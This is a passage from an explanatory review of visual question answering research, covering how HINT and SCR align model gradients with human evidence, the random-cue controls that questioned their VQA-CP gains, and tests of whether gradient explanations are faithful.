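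They built this set in three ways. With VQA-HAT, they took the six regions with the highest human scores under HINT's formula. With VQA-X, they extracted the nouns from each written justification and looked for detected objects whose category names had similar meanings, as measured by word vectors. The third method did the same with the nouns in the question and its correct answer, so it required no annotation beyond the VQA data.

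SCR's influence-strengthening loss compares the set with everything outside it:

L_infl = min over i in I of Σ max(Sⱼ − Sᵢ, 0), summed over all j outside I

Each object in the set is given a total, which is the sum of the amounts by which the sensitivities of objects outside the set exceed its own. The loss is the smallest of these totals, so it is zero when at least one object in the set has a sensitivity at least as high as that of every object outside.

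In the example with three regions, suppose the set contains regions 1 and 2. Region 3's sensitivity exceeds region 1's by 0.2 but does not exceed region 2's, so the totals are 0.2 and 0, and the loss is the smaller one, 0. SCR would not change these sensitivities, whereas HINT would change all three. If the set contained only region 1, the total would be 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, the same as HINT's loss. SCR is therefore stricter when the set identifies the evidence more narrowly.

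The object with the smallest total becomes the key object, here region 2. The candidates come from the human record, but the choice among them depends on the model's own sensitivities. SCR would treat region 2 as the key object even if it was in the set only because it lay beside the important object.

The rest of the method deals with wrong answers that are sensitive to the right object, such as "hot dog" for the man eating a banana. Wu and Mooney collect up to five answers that the model currently prefers to the correct one, a set they call the bucket B. They then compare each answer's sensitivity to the key object, S*(a), with that of the correct answer:

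L_crit = Σ w(a) [S*(a) − S*(correct)], summed over the answers a in B

The weight w(a) is small when two answers mean nearly the same thing, so "cattle" adds little to the loss when the correct answer is "cow". Suppose region 2 is the banana, with a sensitivity of 0.4 for "banana" and 0.7 for "hot dog". If "hot dog" is the only answer in the bucket and its weight is 0.5, the loss is 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.15.

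This loss can fall below zero. If the sensitivity for "hot dog" fell to 0.2, the loss would be −0.1, and a further fall in sensitivity would reduce it again. Training stops pushing this sensitivity down once the model prefers "banana", because "hot dog" then leaves the bucket. The self-critical loss therefore depends on whether the model answers correctly, while the influence-strengthening loss applies to right and wrong answers alike.

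Penalising the wrong answer this way is in tension with Wu and Mooney's aim that sensitivities reflect attributes an object might have in other pictures. By that reasoning, a good model's score for "hot dog" should be sensitive to the banana in the man's hand, because replacing it with a hot dog should raise that score. High sensitivity for a wrong answer can therefore mean either that the model misreads the region or that the model is using the right region.

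Wu and Mooney first train UpDn normally, then fine-tune it with the influence-strengthening loss, and finally add the self-critical loss. In the version with written justifications, fine-tuning uses only the training questions that have a justification.

They also tried SCR on 1,000 artificial points from two clusters that differ only in horizontal position. In the most unbalanced version, one cluster supplied 5% of the training points and 95% of the test points. They marked the horizontal coordinate as the evidence, and fine-tuning moved the class boundary closer to its unbiased position. However, the vertical coordinate held no useful information, so the network's main fault was probably a bias towards the common class, and correcting that is different from redirecting a model from the wrong evidence to the right evidence.

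### Accuracy on VQA-CP

The two papers reported these scores on VQA-CP v2, the out-of-distribution test, and on ordinary VQA v2. All the models build on UpDn, and the baselines differ slightly because each team trained its own.

| Reported by | Training | VQA-CP overall | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selvaraju and colleagues | UpDn alone | 39.49 | 45.21 | 11.96 | 42.98 | 62.85 |
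| Selvaraju and colleagues | Attention alignment | 39.37 | 43.02 | 11.89 | 45.00 | 63.24 |
| Selvaraju and colleagues | HINT | 46.73 | 67.27 | 10.61 | 45.88 | 63.38 |
| Wu and Mooney | UpDn alone | 39.7 | 42.7 | 11.9 | 46.1 | 63.5 |
| Wu and Mooney | SCR, question and answer nouns | 48.5 | 70.4 | 10.4 | 47.3 | 62.3 |
| Wu and Mooney | SCR, VQA-HAT maps | 49.2 | 71.6 | 10.7 | 47.5 | 62.2 |
| Wu and Mooney | SCR, VQA-X justifications | 49.5 | 72.4 | 10.9 | 48.0 | 62.2 |

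HINT raised UpDn's accuracy by 7.2 points using human maps for about 6% of the data, and by about 5 points using maps for 1.5%. The best earlier method on the same base model had reached 41.2%. SCR then set a new record of 49.5%. Wu and Mooney list HINT at 47.7%, a point higher than the HINT paper reports. These were large improvements in 2019 on a test where most VQA models had done poorly.

Nearly all of the improvement came from yes/no questions. HINT gained 22 points on these and about 3 on the "other" category, but lost a point on questions that ask for a number, where a model has most to gain from looking at the right things. SCR followed the same pattern. Wu and Mooney attribute SCR's weakness on number questions to its loss, which centres on one key object and so does not encourage the model to consider all of the objects together, as counting requires.

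A large rise on yes/no questions evidently does not require human evidence. The earlier record holder trained UpDn against an opponent model given only the question, and used no record of relevant regions. It still scored 65.5% on yes/no questions, close to HINT's 67.3%. It did much worse on the "other" category, at 35.5%, so HINT's advantage was that it improved yes/no accuracy without doing worse on the remaining answers.

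SCR's results support the same conclusion. The version that took its objects from the question and answer scored 48.5%, above HINT with human maps. Its object sets contained only 57% of the objects in the VQA-X sets and 54% of those in the VQA-HAT sets, yet it scored only 1.0 and 0.7 points below the versions that used those sets. Either the overlapping objects were the ones that mattered, or the choice of objects had little effect on the gain. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, later reproduced the gains, at 48.2% for HINT and 49.1% for SCR, and got almost the same results with random importance scores.

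Most of SCR's accuracy gain came from the influence-strengthening loss. With VQA-X justifications, this loss alone raised accuracy from 39.7% to 47.8%, and adding the self-critical loss raised it another 1.7 points. Wu and Mooney reported these comparisons on the VQA-CP test set, and their main result matches the score for the best combination of weights, so it may be slightly too high. With both losses active, though, scores ranged only from 48.7% to 49.5% across the weights they tried.

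On VQA v2, where guessing from the question's wording still improves accuracy, HINT gained half a point. For that dataset, Selvaraju and colleagues also applied the task loss to training questions without human maps, which makes the comparison with VQA-CP uneven. Wu and Mooney call SCR's results on VQA v2 competitive and say that their criticism of wrong answers at least does no harm, but all three versions of SCR scored 1.2 to 1.3 points below their own baseline.

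### Changes in the explanations

Accuracy is only indirect evidence of which image regions a model's gradients highlight, so both teams also measured the gradients. Selvaraju and colleagues ranked the regions in unseen images by the model's sensitivity to them and compared this ranking with the human scores. The rank correlation was −0.09 for UpDn trained on VQA v2 and 0.18 after HINT. Training therefore improved agreement on new images, though it remained weak. The measure is close to the quantity that HINT trains on, and it measures only plausibility.

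Training a model's gradients to match human evidence makes the model use that evidence only if the gradients are faithful, meaning that they reflect how much each region affects the answer. Selvaraju and colleagues tested this by masking one region at a time, rerunning the model and recording the change in the score of its predicted answer. Ranking regions by this change correlated at 0.48 with ranking them by gradient sensitivity, but at only 0.10 with ranking them by attention weight. They argued from this that aligning gradients makes a model use the regions people use, whereas aligning attention only makes it predict a map that looks like a human's.

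The comparison supports gradients over attention, but 0.48 is a moderate correlation, so many regions must have been placed quite differently in the two rankings. The test also used the predicted answer, while HINT trains the gradients of the correct one. HINT also changes these gradients during training. For the argument to hold, they must track the effect of masking after training as well as before, and a single pair of correlations cannot establish that.

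Selvaraju and colleagues also applied HINT to image captioning, using outlines of objects instead of human attention maps. The correlation between gradients and outlines rose from 0.008 to 0.17, an increase similar to that in VQA. But caption quality changed little. The standard score rose from 0.90 to 0.92 on a test with unfamiliar combinations of objects and fell from 1.06 to 1.04 on the ordinary test.

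Forty-two online workers saw both captioning models' explanations for the same correct caption and judged which model seemed more reasonable. They preferred the HINT model in 49.9% of responses and the original in 33.1%. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that HINT makes the model more trustworthy, but their study shows that people trust it more, which is good only if the explanations are accurate.

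Wu and Mooney also used a more direct measure of the problem that concerned them, the false sensitivity rate. This is the share of all test questions that the model answers wrongly and for which its wrong answer is more sensitive to the key object than the correct answer is. The rate was 35.5% for UpDn and fell to 20.4% with VQA-HAT maps, 19.6% with VQA-X justifications and 22.6% with nouns from the question and answer.

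Part of that drop follows from higher accuracy, because a correct answer cannot count as false sensitivity. A rough correction is to treat the accuracy score as the share of questions answered correctly. By that measure, UpDn was wrong on about 60% of the questions, and 59% of those errors showed false sensitivity. After SCR with VQA-X, the model was wrong on about 51%, and 39% of those errors showed it. So the gradients changed in the intended direction by more than the accuracy gain explains. This is expected, because the loss penalises false sensitivity, and it does not show whether the model came to use the object differently.

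### Aligning other explanations

HINT and SCR change the answering model so that its gradients match human evidence. In the earlier *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, Wu and Mooney (2018) instead changed the explanation to fit the model. Their system answers a question and then writes a sentence justifying the answer, with some of its words linked to objects in the picture. They froze the answering part before training the part that writes the justification.

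For each human justification in VQA-X, one method computed two Grad-CAM vectors with one number per object. One vector explains the model's answer, and the other explains the probability of the justification. If their cosine similarity was below 0.3, the method dropped the justification from training, on the grounds that it described evidence the model had not used. About 30% of the justifications failed this test at the end of training. An additional loss increased the similarity for those that remained.

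On test questions, the average similarity was 0.38 after training on a random selection of sentences, 0.45 after filtering and 0.56 with the additional loss. Because the last version was trained directly on this measure, a separate check is more informative. Wu and Mooney used LIME, a method that hides random combinations of objects and fits a simple linear model to the effect on the answer. The match between the objects LIME found most influential and those linked to the sentence rose from 0.59 to 0.69. Because the answering part was frozen, the training could not make the model's own gradients look better, which is one worry about HINT.

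SOrT (Sub-question Oriented Tuning) aligns the gradients of different questions about the same picture. Dharur, Tendulkar and colleagues (2021), in *SOrT-ing VQA Models*, observed that a model may correctly answer "Was this taken in the daytime?" and then fail on "Is the sky bright?" They took Grad-CAM vectors from the layer that combines image and question, calling them G_R for the main question, G_S for a relevant sub-question and G_I for an irrelevant one, and added the loss

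L = max(0, cos(G_R, G_I) − cos(G_R, G_S))

The loss is zero when the main question resembles the sub-question at least as closely as it resembles the irrelevant one. Training needs only a record of which questions belong together, not a human map.

Dharur and colleagues measured consistency, the share of sub-questions a model gets right when it has answered the main question correctly. Their method, SOrT, raised consistency from 71.8% to 78.3%, compared with 76.8% for an earlier method that aligned attention maps. Overall accuracy fell from 65.0% to 64.1%. But SOrT also trains directly on the answers to the sub-questions, and their figures imply that accuracy on sub-questions rose from 58% to 66% even when the model got the main question wrong. Much of the improvement may therefore come from this direct training, and a smaller part from the gradient loss. The correlation with VQA-HAT maps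 increased only from 0.080 to 0.103.

Human attention maps exist for only a fraction of the data. Qiao, Dong and Xu (2017), in *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering*, addressed this shortage by training a network on the VQA-HAT maps to generate maps for every question. Patro, Anupriy and Namboodiri (2020), in *Explanation vs Attention*, instead computed a gradient-based Grad-CAM map for the correct answer and trained the attention map to resemble it. They trained a second network to distinguish the two kinds of map, and trained the attention layer to produce maps that the second network would misclassify as Grad-CAM maps.

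In an older attention model, the rank correlation between attention and human maps rose from 0.243 to 0.307, although the human maps were not used in training. Accuracy on the first version of the VQA dataset rose from 56.7% to 63.6%, but the gain is smaller when measured against the 58.7% that the model's designers had published. The method raised a stronger model's accuracy from 64.2% to 67.1%.

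Patro and colleagues also ran a control with random maps in place of Grad-CAM. Random maps that overlapped by 7% gave 55.2% accuracy, and those that overlapped by 20% gave 57.3%, so the content of the maps seemed to matter in this setting. These were in-distribution tests, where weakening a language prior brings no advantage. Another possible reason for the gain is that a Grad-CAM map for the correct answer depends on that answer, and may contain information about it that an attention map computed from the image and question alone would lack.

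Researchers have since returned to supervising attention, now in large vision-language models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026) use a separate model to locate the objects mentioned in each reasoning step, and train the attention to fall on those areas. The target therefore comes from the model's written reasoning, whereas earlier methods derived it from the image and question. Their method scored higher on average across 25 benchmarks than earlier ways of steering attention. They also found that such models attend too much to the border of the image, but that moving attention towards the centre did not by itself account for the gains.

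## Did the accuracy gains come from better use of the evidence?

HINT and SCR raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP by seven to ten points, and both teams attributed the gains to the human evidence. If they were right, a model trained towards other regions should gain less or nothing. Shrestha and colleagues tested this by repeating the training with deliberately wrong importance scores.

### Training on the wrong regions

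They first trained UpDn normally, then fine-tuned it on the questions that have human records, using VQA-HAT maps for HINT and VQA-X justifications for SCR. In the inverted-cue control, they replaced every human importance score H with 1 − H. Scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 became 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so HINT penalised the model for being most sensitive to the region people found most useful. In the random-cue control, they drew each region's score at random between 0 and 1. One version kept the same random scores throughout training, and another drew new ones in every epoch (a pass through the training data).

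These are the average accuracies over five runs, in percent. The yes/no and "other" columns break down the VQA-CP test score.

| Training | VQA-CP training set | VQA-CP test | Yes/no | Other | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn alone | 84.0 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human scores | 73.9 | 48.2 | 65.2 | 47.5 | 61.3 |
| HINT, inverted | 71.2 | 48.0 | 67.2 | 47.1 | 60.3 |
| HINT, fixed random | 72.0 | 48.1 | 66.9 | 46.9 | 59.5 |
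| HINT, redrawn random | 71.9 | 48.1 | 67.1 | 46.9 | 59.4 |
| SCR, human scores | 75.9 | 49.1 | 70.3 | 48.0 | 61.3 |
| SCR, inverted | 75.7 | 49.2 | 73.4 | 46.4 | 59.1 |
| SCR, fixed random | 70.0 | 49.1 | 74.7 | 45.1 | 61.4 |
| SCR, redrawn random | 69.6 | 49.2 | 74.7 | 45.1 | 61.5 |

HINT's test accuracy was eight points higher than UpDn's, and SCR's was nine points higher. Across the four kinds of score, HINT's accuracy varied by only 0.2 points and SCR's by 0.1. A model trained to respond least to the relevant regions did as well as one trained to respond most to them.

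HINT still produced the whole gain with redrawn scores, which is especially hard to reconcile with the original explanation because these scores give the model no stable target. Any two regions are in the "wrong" order about half the time, so HINT's ranking loss averages ½ Σ |Sᵢ − Sⱼ| over all pairs of regions, where Sᵢ is the model's sensitivity to region i. The only reliable way to lower that sum is to make the sensitivities more equal, so HINT with redrawn scores in effect penalizes differences in sensitivity between regions.

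SCR's original results gave some sign of this. Wu and Mooney varied the number of possibly influential objects per image from 4 to 10, and accuracy stayed between 48.3% and 49.2%. When the set includes ten of 36 objects, the loss provides little information about where the evidence is.

A second group, Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), reproduced the inverted-cue result in *Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering*. HINT reached 47.5% with human scores and 47.2% with inverted ones. They also tried the control on CSS-V, which uses human attention maps to make artificially altered training examples. It scored 57.9% with the real maps and 58.1% with inverted ones.

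### How similar the models were

Shrestha and colleagues tested whether the small differences between versions could be due to chance. They sampled 5,000 non-overlapping groups of test questions, averaged each group's accuracy over the five runs, and compared versions with Welch's t-test. Every version differed clearly from UpDn. No p-value was below 0.3 between versions of the same method, so they could not reject the hypothesis that those versions were equally accurate.

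The test was sensitive enough to be informative, although finding no significant difference does not show that the two models are equal. HINT with human scores beat HINT with inverted scores by 0.2 points at a p-value of 0.3, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.2. The true advantage of the human scores could be as large as 0.6 points, which is still a small part of an eight-point gain. This calculation mostly accounts for random variation in the choice of test questions. Five runs per version give less information about random variation in training.

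Shrestha and colleagues also counted how often two models agreed, meaning that both were right or both were wrong on a question. HINT with human scores agreed with its three control versions on 89.7% to 91.9% of questions, and with plain UpDn on 83.6%. For SCR, the figures were 89.3% to 92.0% and 85.6%. They conclude that the versions do not work in fundamentally different ways.

The overlaps are weaker evidence than the accuracies. An agreement of 91.9% leaves 8.1% of questions on which one model was right and the other wrong, or about 4% in each direction. The two random versions of HINT agreed with each other on 96.9%, so human scores produced a slightly different model, though not a more accurate one. Two models can also both answer a question correctly when only one of them used the picture.

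The controls show that the gain does not require correct evidence. They do not by themselves prove that the model trained on human scores improved for the same reason as the others, since two different causes could produce gains of the same size. That would be quite a coincidence across two methods and three kinds of wrong score, but explaining what did cause the gain would make the case stronger.

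### Regularisation as the alternative explanation

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation, meaning changes to training that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. On this view, the extra loss disrupts what UpDn has learned, including its language priors. Losing those priors raises a model's accuracy on VQA-CP, because they favour wrong answers on the test set.

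For yes/no questions, "no" is the more common answer in VQA-CP's training set and "yes" in its test set. UpDn learns a bias towards "no", so anything that weakens this bias will raise its test score, whichever image regions the extra loss rewards. This fits the gains, which were large on yes/no questions and small elsewhere. On questions that ask for a number, where a model has to find and count objects, HINT's accuracy was 13.5% to 13.9%, whichever kind of region scores it was trained with, compared with 12.0% for UpDn.

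Two other results support this account. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR, even with human scores. Accuracy on VQA v2, where the priors still hold in the test set, fell from 64.4% to 61.3% with both methods. Like Selvaraju and colleagues, Shrestha and colleagues saw small improvements on VQA v2 when they applied the task loss to the whole training set. When they fine-tuned only on questions with human records, as in the VQA-CP experiments, accuracy on VQA v2 fell steadily.

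They argue that a model with real visual grounding would improve on both the training and the test questions. But UpDn scored 83.4% on the VQA v2 training questions and 64.4% on unseen ones, so it had partly memorised the training answers. A model that memorised less would score lower on the training questions even if it used the image better. The fall in accuracy on unseen VQA v2 questions is better evidence about grounding, because memorised answers do not help with those.

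To test their explanation, Shrestha and colleagues built a regulariser that uses no evidence about regions and no gradients with respect to the image. It simply trains the model to give every answer a score of zero:

L = BCE(P, A) + λ BCE(P, 0)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the ordinary VQA loss, which treats each candidate answer as a separate yes-or-no prediction. P holds the model's scores for all candidate answers and A holds the correct scores. The first term rewards correct answers. The second penalises any score above zero, including the score of the correct answer. (The main text of the paper sets λ to 1, and its appendix gives 2.)

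This loss raised UpDn's accuracy on the VQA-CP test to 48.9% when applied to a fixed 1% of the training questions, 48.5% with a new 1% in every epoch, and 48.2% with all the questions. These scores match HINT's and nearly match SCR's. Accuracy on VQA v2 also fell less, to between 62.4% and 62.6%.

Let z be an answer's raw score before σ turns it into p, and let y be its correct value. The slope of the combined loss with respect to z is (p − y) + λp. The second term of the loss, the regulariser, adds the λp, which pushes z down in proportion to p. If the model gives "no" 0.9 and "yes" 0.1, the regulariser pushes "no" down nine times as strongly as "yes".

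The combined loss is lowest at p = y/(1 + λ). Suppose that for some type of training question, "no" is correct with frequency 0.9 and "yes" with frequency 0.1. With λ = 1, their scores would settle at 0.45 and 0.05. "No" still has the higher score, but its lead in raw score falls from 4.4 to 2.7. Something in the picture that adds 3 to the raw score of "yes" would now change the answer, which it would not have done before.

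This example complicates the contrast between regularisation and grounding. Weakening a prior can make more answers depend on the image, which would in one sense be a better use of the evidence, even though training never indicated where the evidence was. But the smaller lead also makes it easier for irrelevant features to change "no" to "yes", and this too raises accuracy on this test because "yes" is so often correct. Test accuracy alone can't distinguish between these possibilities.

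### What VQA-CP rewards

In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) measured how well a model can score on VQA-CP without understanding anything. Their group includes all three people who wrote the random-cue study, so the two papers are not independent criticisms. They point out that the answer frequencies in the training and test sets are roughly the inverse of each other. If "no" is a common answer in training to questions that open with certain words, it is a rare answer in the test set to questions that open with the same words.

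One of their baselines exploits this directly by reading only the question's opening words and picking an answer at random, with higher probability for answers that were rarer in training. A second takes an ordinary UpDn model and always outputs its second-highest-scoring answer. A third, closer to real methods, pairs each training question with a picture from a different question and penalises the model for giving the correct answer a high score, with a weight λ on the penalty.

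Teney and colleagues tested the same models on 8,000 questions held out from VQA-CP's training set to measure how much accuracy the models lost when answer frequencies matched those in training.

| Model | VQA-CP test | Yes/no | Other | Held-out training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers, inverted frequencies | 31.8 | 83.3 | 0.0 | 24.4 |
| UpDn | 38.8 | 43.0 | 44.0 | 64.7 |
| UpDn, favourite answer forbidden | 40.6 | 82.4 | 22.3 | 30.9 |
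| UpDn, wrong-picture penalty (λ = 12) | 55.4 | 83.9 | 44.2 | 54.2 |

Random guessing scored 83.3% on yes/no questions, well above the 72.4% reported for SCR. A large gain on these questions is therefore no evidence that a model has started to use the picture. The wrong-picture penalty beat HINT and SCR overall, but it gained almost nothing on "other" questions and lost 10.5 points on the held-out ones.

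The usual check for harm under ordinary conditions, training a new model on VQA v2, would have hidden most of that loss. Yes/no answers in VQA v2 are fairly balanced, so the method had less of an imbalance to reverse, and the same penalty lowered accuracy by only 2.7 points. The original HINT and SCR papers both used this check. Teney and colleagues object that it evaluates a second model, trained on different data, and so provides little information about the one that did well on VQA-CP.

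VQA-CP also has no official validation set, and many teams chose their settings by looking at test scores. This undermines the test, which is meant to imitate conditions nobody knows in advance. A team that adjusts a penalty until the test score peaks may unintentionally be tuning how strongly the model reverses the answer frequencies in its training data.

Teney and colleagues recommend judging methods on "other" questions, which have too many possible answers for lucky guessing. Gains on these questions were very small in Shrestha and colleagues' runs. HINT with human scores beat UpDn by 0.3 points and SCR beat it by 0.8, while the zero-answer loss beat it by 0.6 or 0.7. HINT's original paper reported a gain of 2.9 points, but its UpDn baseline scored 43.0%, about four points lower than the one Shrestha and colleagues trained.

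Han and colleagues reached a similar view of the benchmark. They call the effect "inverse language bias", meaning that the model still answers from the wording of the question, but in the opposite direction. To demonstrate it, they trained a model in two alternating rounds, first on the correct answers and then with the model's own top predictions removed from the list of correct answers. Adding this to LMH, an existing method that counteracts priors, raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 52.7% to 58.1% but lowered it on VQA v2 from 56.4% to 43.3%.

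This evidence makes regularisation a credible explanation, but Shrestha and colleagues do not trace how a penalty on image gradients weakens the prior. They show that training accuracy falls and that the zero-answer loss, which has a similar effect, produces a similar gain. That loss acts on answer scores, so its effect on a prior is easy to follow. HINT and SCR act on image gradients, while the prior comes through the question. Making a model equally sensitive to every image region would not obviously make it rely less on the question's wording.

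Teney and colleagues mention another possible source of the gain. The questions with human records have answer frequencies closer to those of the VQA-CP test set than the rest of the training data does. Fine-tuning on them could therefore shift a model's guesses toward answers that are common in the test set, regardless of the importance scores. They note that nobody had investigated this. The random and inverted controls cannot rule it out, because they use the same questions. Fine-tuning on those questions with the task loss alone would be the obvious comparison, but Shrestha and colleagues did not include it.

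In an older experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues used the same human maps to train attention weights instead of gradients, and accuracy did not rise. So the choice of questions was probably not enough to produce the gain, at least for HINT. It also cannot explain why the zero-answer loss worked on all the training questions and on random samples of them.

### Signs that human evidence made some difference

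SCR's overall accuracy was nearly identical with human, inverted and random scores because differences on two types of question roughly cancelled out. With human scores, it got 48.0% on "other" questions, against 46.4% with inverted scores and 45.1% with random ones. On yes/no questions, it did three to four points worse with human scores than with the controls.

Since "other" questions are harder to game, this is the best sign in the accuracy figures that correct evidence helped. But the zero-answer loss reached 47.8% on the same questions without using any evidence, so the human scores may only have avoided the damage that wrong scores cause. HINT showed the same pattern more weakly, with 47.5% for human scores and about 47% for the controls. With human scores, it also kept one to two points more accuracy on VQA v2 than the controls did.

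Shrestha and colleagues looked at grounding more directly with a measure they call Correctly Predicted but Improperly Grounded, or CPIG. It considers only the questions a model answers correctly:

CPIG = (correct answers with improper grounding) / (all correct answers)

An answer counts as improperly grounded if the region with the highest gradient sensitivity is not among the three with the highest human scores. With training on human scores, 70.2% of HINT's correct answers and 80.2% of SCR's were improperly grounded (CPIG). Both figures were lower than for the versions trained on wrong scores, so the human scores did bring the gradients closer to the regions people use. Still, most of the correct answers from both methods were improperly grounded.

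Those percentages are low, but not as low as they seem, because a region picked at random from 36 would be among the top three only 8% of the time. The rule is also strict. If five boxes overlap the same bunch of bananas, a model that is most sensitive to the fourth-ranked box fails, even though it may be using the right part of the image.

CPIG also depends on gradients, in the summed form that HINT and SCR train. If positive and negative components cancel within a region that the model relies on, CPIG will count a well-grounded answer as badly grounded. If training has changed the gradients without changing what the model relies on, CPIG will count a badly grounded answer as well grounded. CPIG measures only how plausible the explanations of correct answers are. The claim that 70% of HINT's correct answers lacked proper grounding holds only if the gradients are faithful.

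The rank correlations between sensitivities and human scores show a less clear pattern. On VQA-CP, the correlation was 0.011 for UpDn and 0.102 for HINT with human scores, but random scores also raised it, to between 0.051 and 0.057. For SCR, the inverted scores gave a higher correlation (0.058) than the human ones (0.034), which Shrestha and colleagues call surprising. All these values are close to zero, so their order may not mean much.

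Han and colleagues found that the share of correct answers with proper grounding differs little between methods. They argue that wrong answers matter too, because they suspect that a model that finds the right object but still answers wrongly has relied on the question's wording. Their measure, Correct Grounding Difference (CGD), is the share of correct answers with proper grounding minus the share of wrong answers with it. They used attention weights instead of gradients and considered up to four regions per image.

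For HINT with human scores, the shares were 45.2% and 34.9%, a difference of 10.3 points. With inverted scores they were 42.0% and 39.1%, a difference of 2.9 points, slightly below UpDn's 3.9. Two versions of HINT with almost the same accuracy therefore differed clearly in how closely correct answers were associated with attention to the right place. This is evidence against the strongest reading of the random-cue study, that human scores made no difference to the model. It also fits Selvaraju and colleagues' report that HINT, although it trains only gradients, increased the overlap between the model's most attended box and human evidence from 0.57 to 0.63.

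CGD has other problems besides its reliance on attention weights. A wrong answer with attention in the right place may be a simple misreading, such as calling a ripe banana green, but CGD still counts it against the model. A high CGD also doesn't require human evidence. An ensemble method that only corrects for common answers scored 11.3, a little above HINT, and Han and colleagues' own method scored up to 17.4. A different VQA model with no correction scored 14.6 while answering only 37.9% of the questions correctly.

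That last case shows that grounding and accuracy can be only loosely connected on this benchmark. Reich and Schultz (2024) explain in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* that, to answer from the evidence, a model has to rely on the right part of the image and also reason correctly about it. Better grounding may therefore not raise accuracy if the model still reasons poorly, and a test that allows shortcuts can let accuracy rise without better grounding. They found that VQA-CP allows shortcuts, since UpDn answered about 36% of the benchmark's questions correctly despite bad grounding.

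The same reasoning limits what the random-cue control can show. Equal accuracy on VQA-CP with human and random cues refutes the claim that better grounding produced the gain, but it does not show whether human scores improved grounding in a way that did not raise accuracy on the benchmark. Other teams have since retested HINT and SCR, and one defence of the methods is that many of the human cues were faulty, which would have given them little chance of beating random ones.

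## How is the faithfulness of an explanation tested, and how do gradients fare?

Measures of grounding such as CPIG rely on the assumption that gradients are faithful. Researchers cannot directly check what an answer depended on, so they test this assumption by altering the input or the model, or by using images in which they know where the evidence is.

### Hiding one region at a time

The simplest test is leave-one-out occlusion, the masking test that gave Selvaraju and colleagues their correlation of 0.48 for UpDn. It scores a region by how far the model's confidence in its original answer falls without that region:

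LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x without region i)

Here f is the model's confidence in the answer it gave for the complete input x. Repeating this for every region ranks the regions, and a gradient-based ranking does well if it agrees with this one. Occlusion takes 36 extra runs for an image with 36 regions, while the gradient takes one backward pass. Reich and colleagues list this extra computation among the drawbacks of occlusion.

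Occlusion measures a real effect on the model, but it understates the importance of regions that duplicate each other, such as two boxes around the same bananas. It also removes a region completely, whereas a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to it, so the two can give different results even when the gradient is calculated correctly. The difference still matters to someone who reads the gradient as a record of the evidence, because they want to know what the model would have answered without the bananas.

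An explanation can also be right about how much a region matters but wrong about whether it supports the answer. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) tests for this by hiding the region with the largest absolute score and checking whether the model's confidence moves in the direction implied by the score's sign. Suppose an explanation gives the awning the largest score, a positive one, but hiding the awning raises the model's confidence in "green" from 0.7 to 0.8. The explanation fails the test because the awning counted against the answer.

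Liu and colleagues applied this test to nine explanation methods. Their VQA models included UpDn and LXMERT. Most of the methods failed often. Raw attention weights were among the worst because they are never negative and so cannot mark evidence against an answer. Multiplying the attention weights by their gradients removed many of the failures, which suggests that gradients help show whether evidence counts for or against an answer. Liu and colleagues did not test HINT's summed gradient, whose sign need not match the effect of hiding the region.

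### Keeping or removing the highest-ranked regions

A user usually looks at the few regions an explanation ranks highest, so a test can treat them as a group. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two such measures for language models in *ERASER* (2019), and Ying and colleagues use them for VQA:

Sufficiency = f(x) − f(only the top regions)

Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(everything except the top regions)

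If the top regions contain the evidence, keeping only them should leave the model's confidence almost unchanged, so low sufficiency scores are good. Removing them should lower its confidence, so high comprehensiveness scores are good. Ying and colleagues average each measure over the top 10%, 25% and 50% of regions.

Here is an invented example with a single top region, for a question about the colour of green bananas:

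| Model and explanation | Whole image | Top region only | Top region removed | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model uses the bananas; explanation ranks the bananas first | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Model uses the bananas; explanation ranks the awning first | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Model guesses from the question; explanation ranks any region first | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

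The two measures separate the good explanation from the bad one when the model uses the picture. When the model guesses from the wording of the question, every explanation gets a perfect sufficiency score, and only the zero for comprehensiveness reveals the problem. Reich and colleagues found that UpDn had good sufficiency but bad comprehensiveness on many questions, and they point out that a model that ignores the image would produce this pattern. A model with two boxes around the same bananas would produce it too, since either box is enough and neither is necessary.

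Reich and colleagues object that researchers usually report each measure as an average over a dataset, and both averages can look good even if few questions score well on both measures. They also object that the measures track only the model's confidence in its original answer. If that confidence fell from 0.40 to 0.395 while its confidence in another answer rose from 0.38 to 0.42, the sufficiency score would be an excellent 0.005, even though the model had changed its answer.

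### Inputs unlike anything in training

All of these tests give the model an image with parts missing, unlike the complete images it was trained on. A fall in confidence may therefore reflect the unfamiliar input as well as the lost evidence. Arras and colleagues raise this concern and extend it to integrated gradients, which run the model on a series of altered images. The plain gradient avoids the problem because it uses only the original input, but any removal test of the plain gradient still has it.

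*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that the usual form of this objection is too weak. If an engineer replaces some input features and a particular trained model's confidence falls, the replacement clearly caused the fall. Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to show what the model has learned to treat as evidence, but training never taught the model how to respond to a blank. Its response therefore depends heavily on accidents such as the random numbers that set its initial weights. Two models that learned the same things from the same data could react differently to the blank, and a removal test would then give their explanations different scores.

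One remedy is to choose a replacement that disturbs the model less. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words from sentences in five ways and measured how far the accuracy of language classifiers fell. The missing words were the same each time, so any difference came from the replacement. Accuracy fell least when they blocked attention to the removed words or replaced them with the mask symbol from pretraining. Replacing words with vectors of zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than using the mask symbol.

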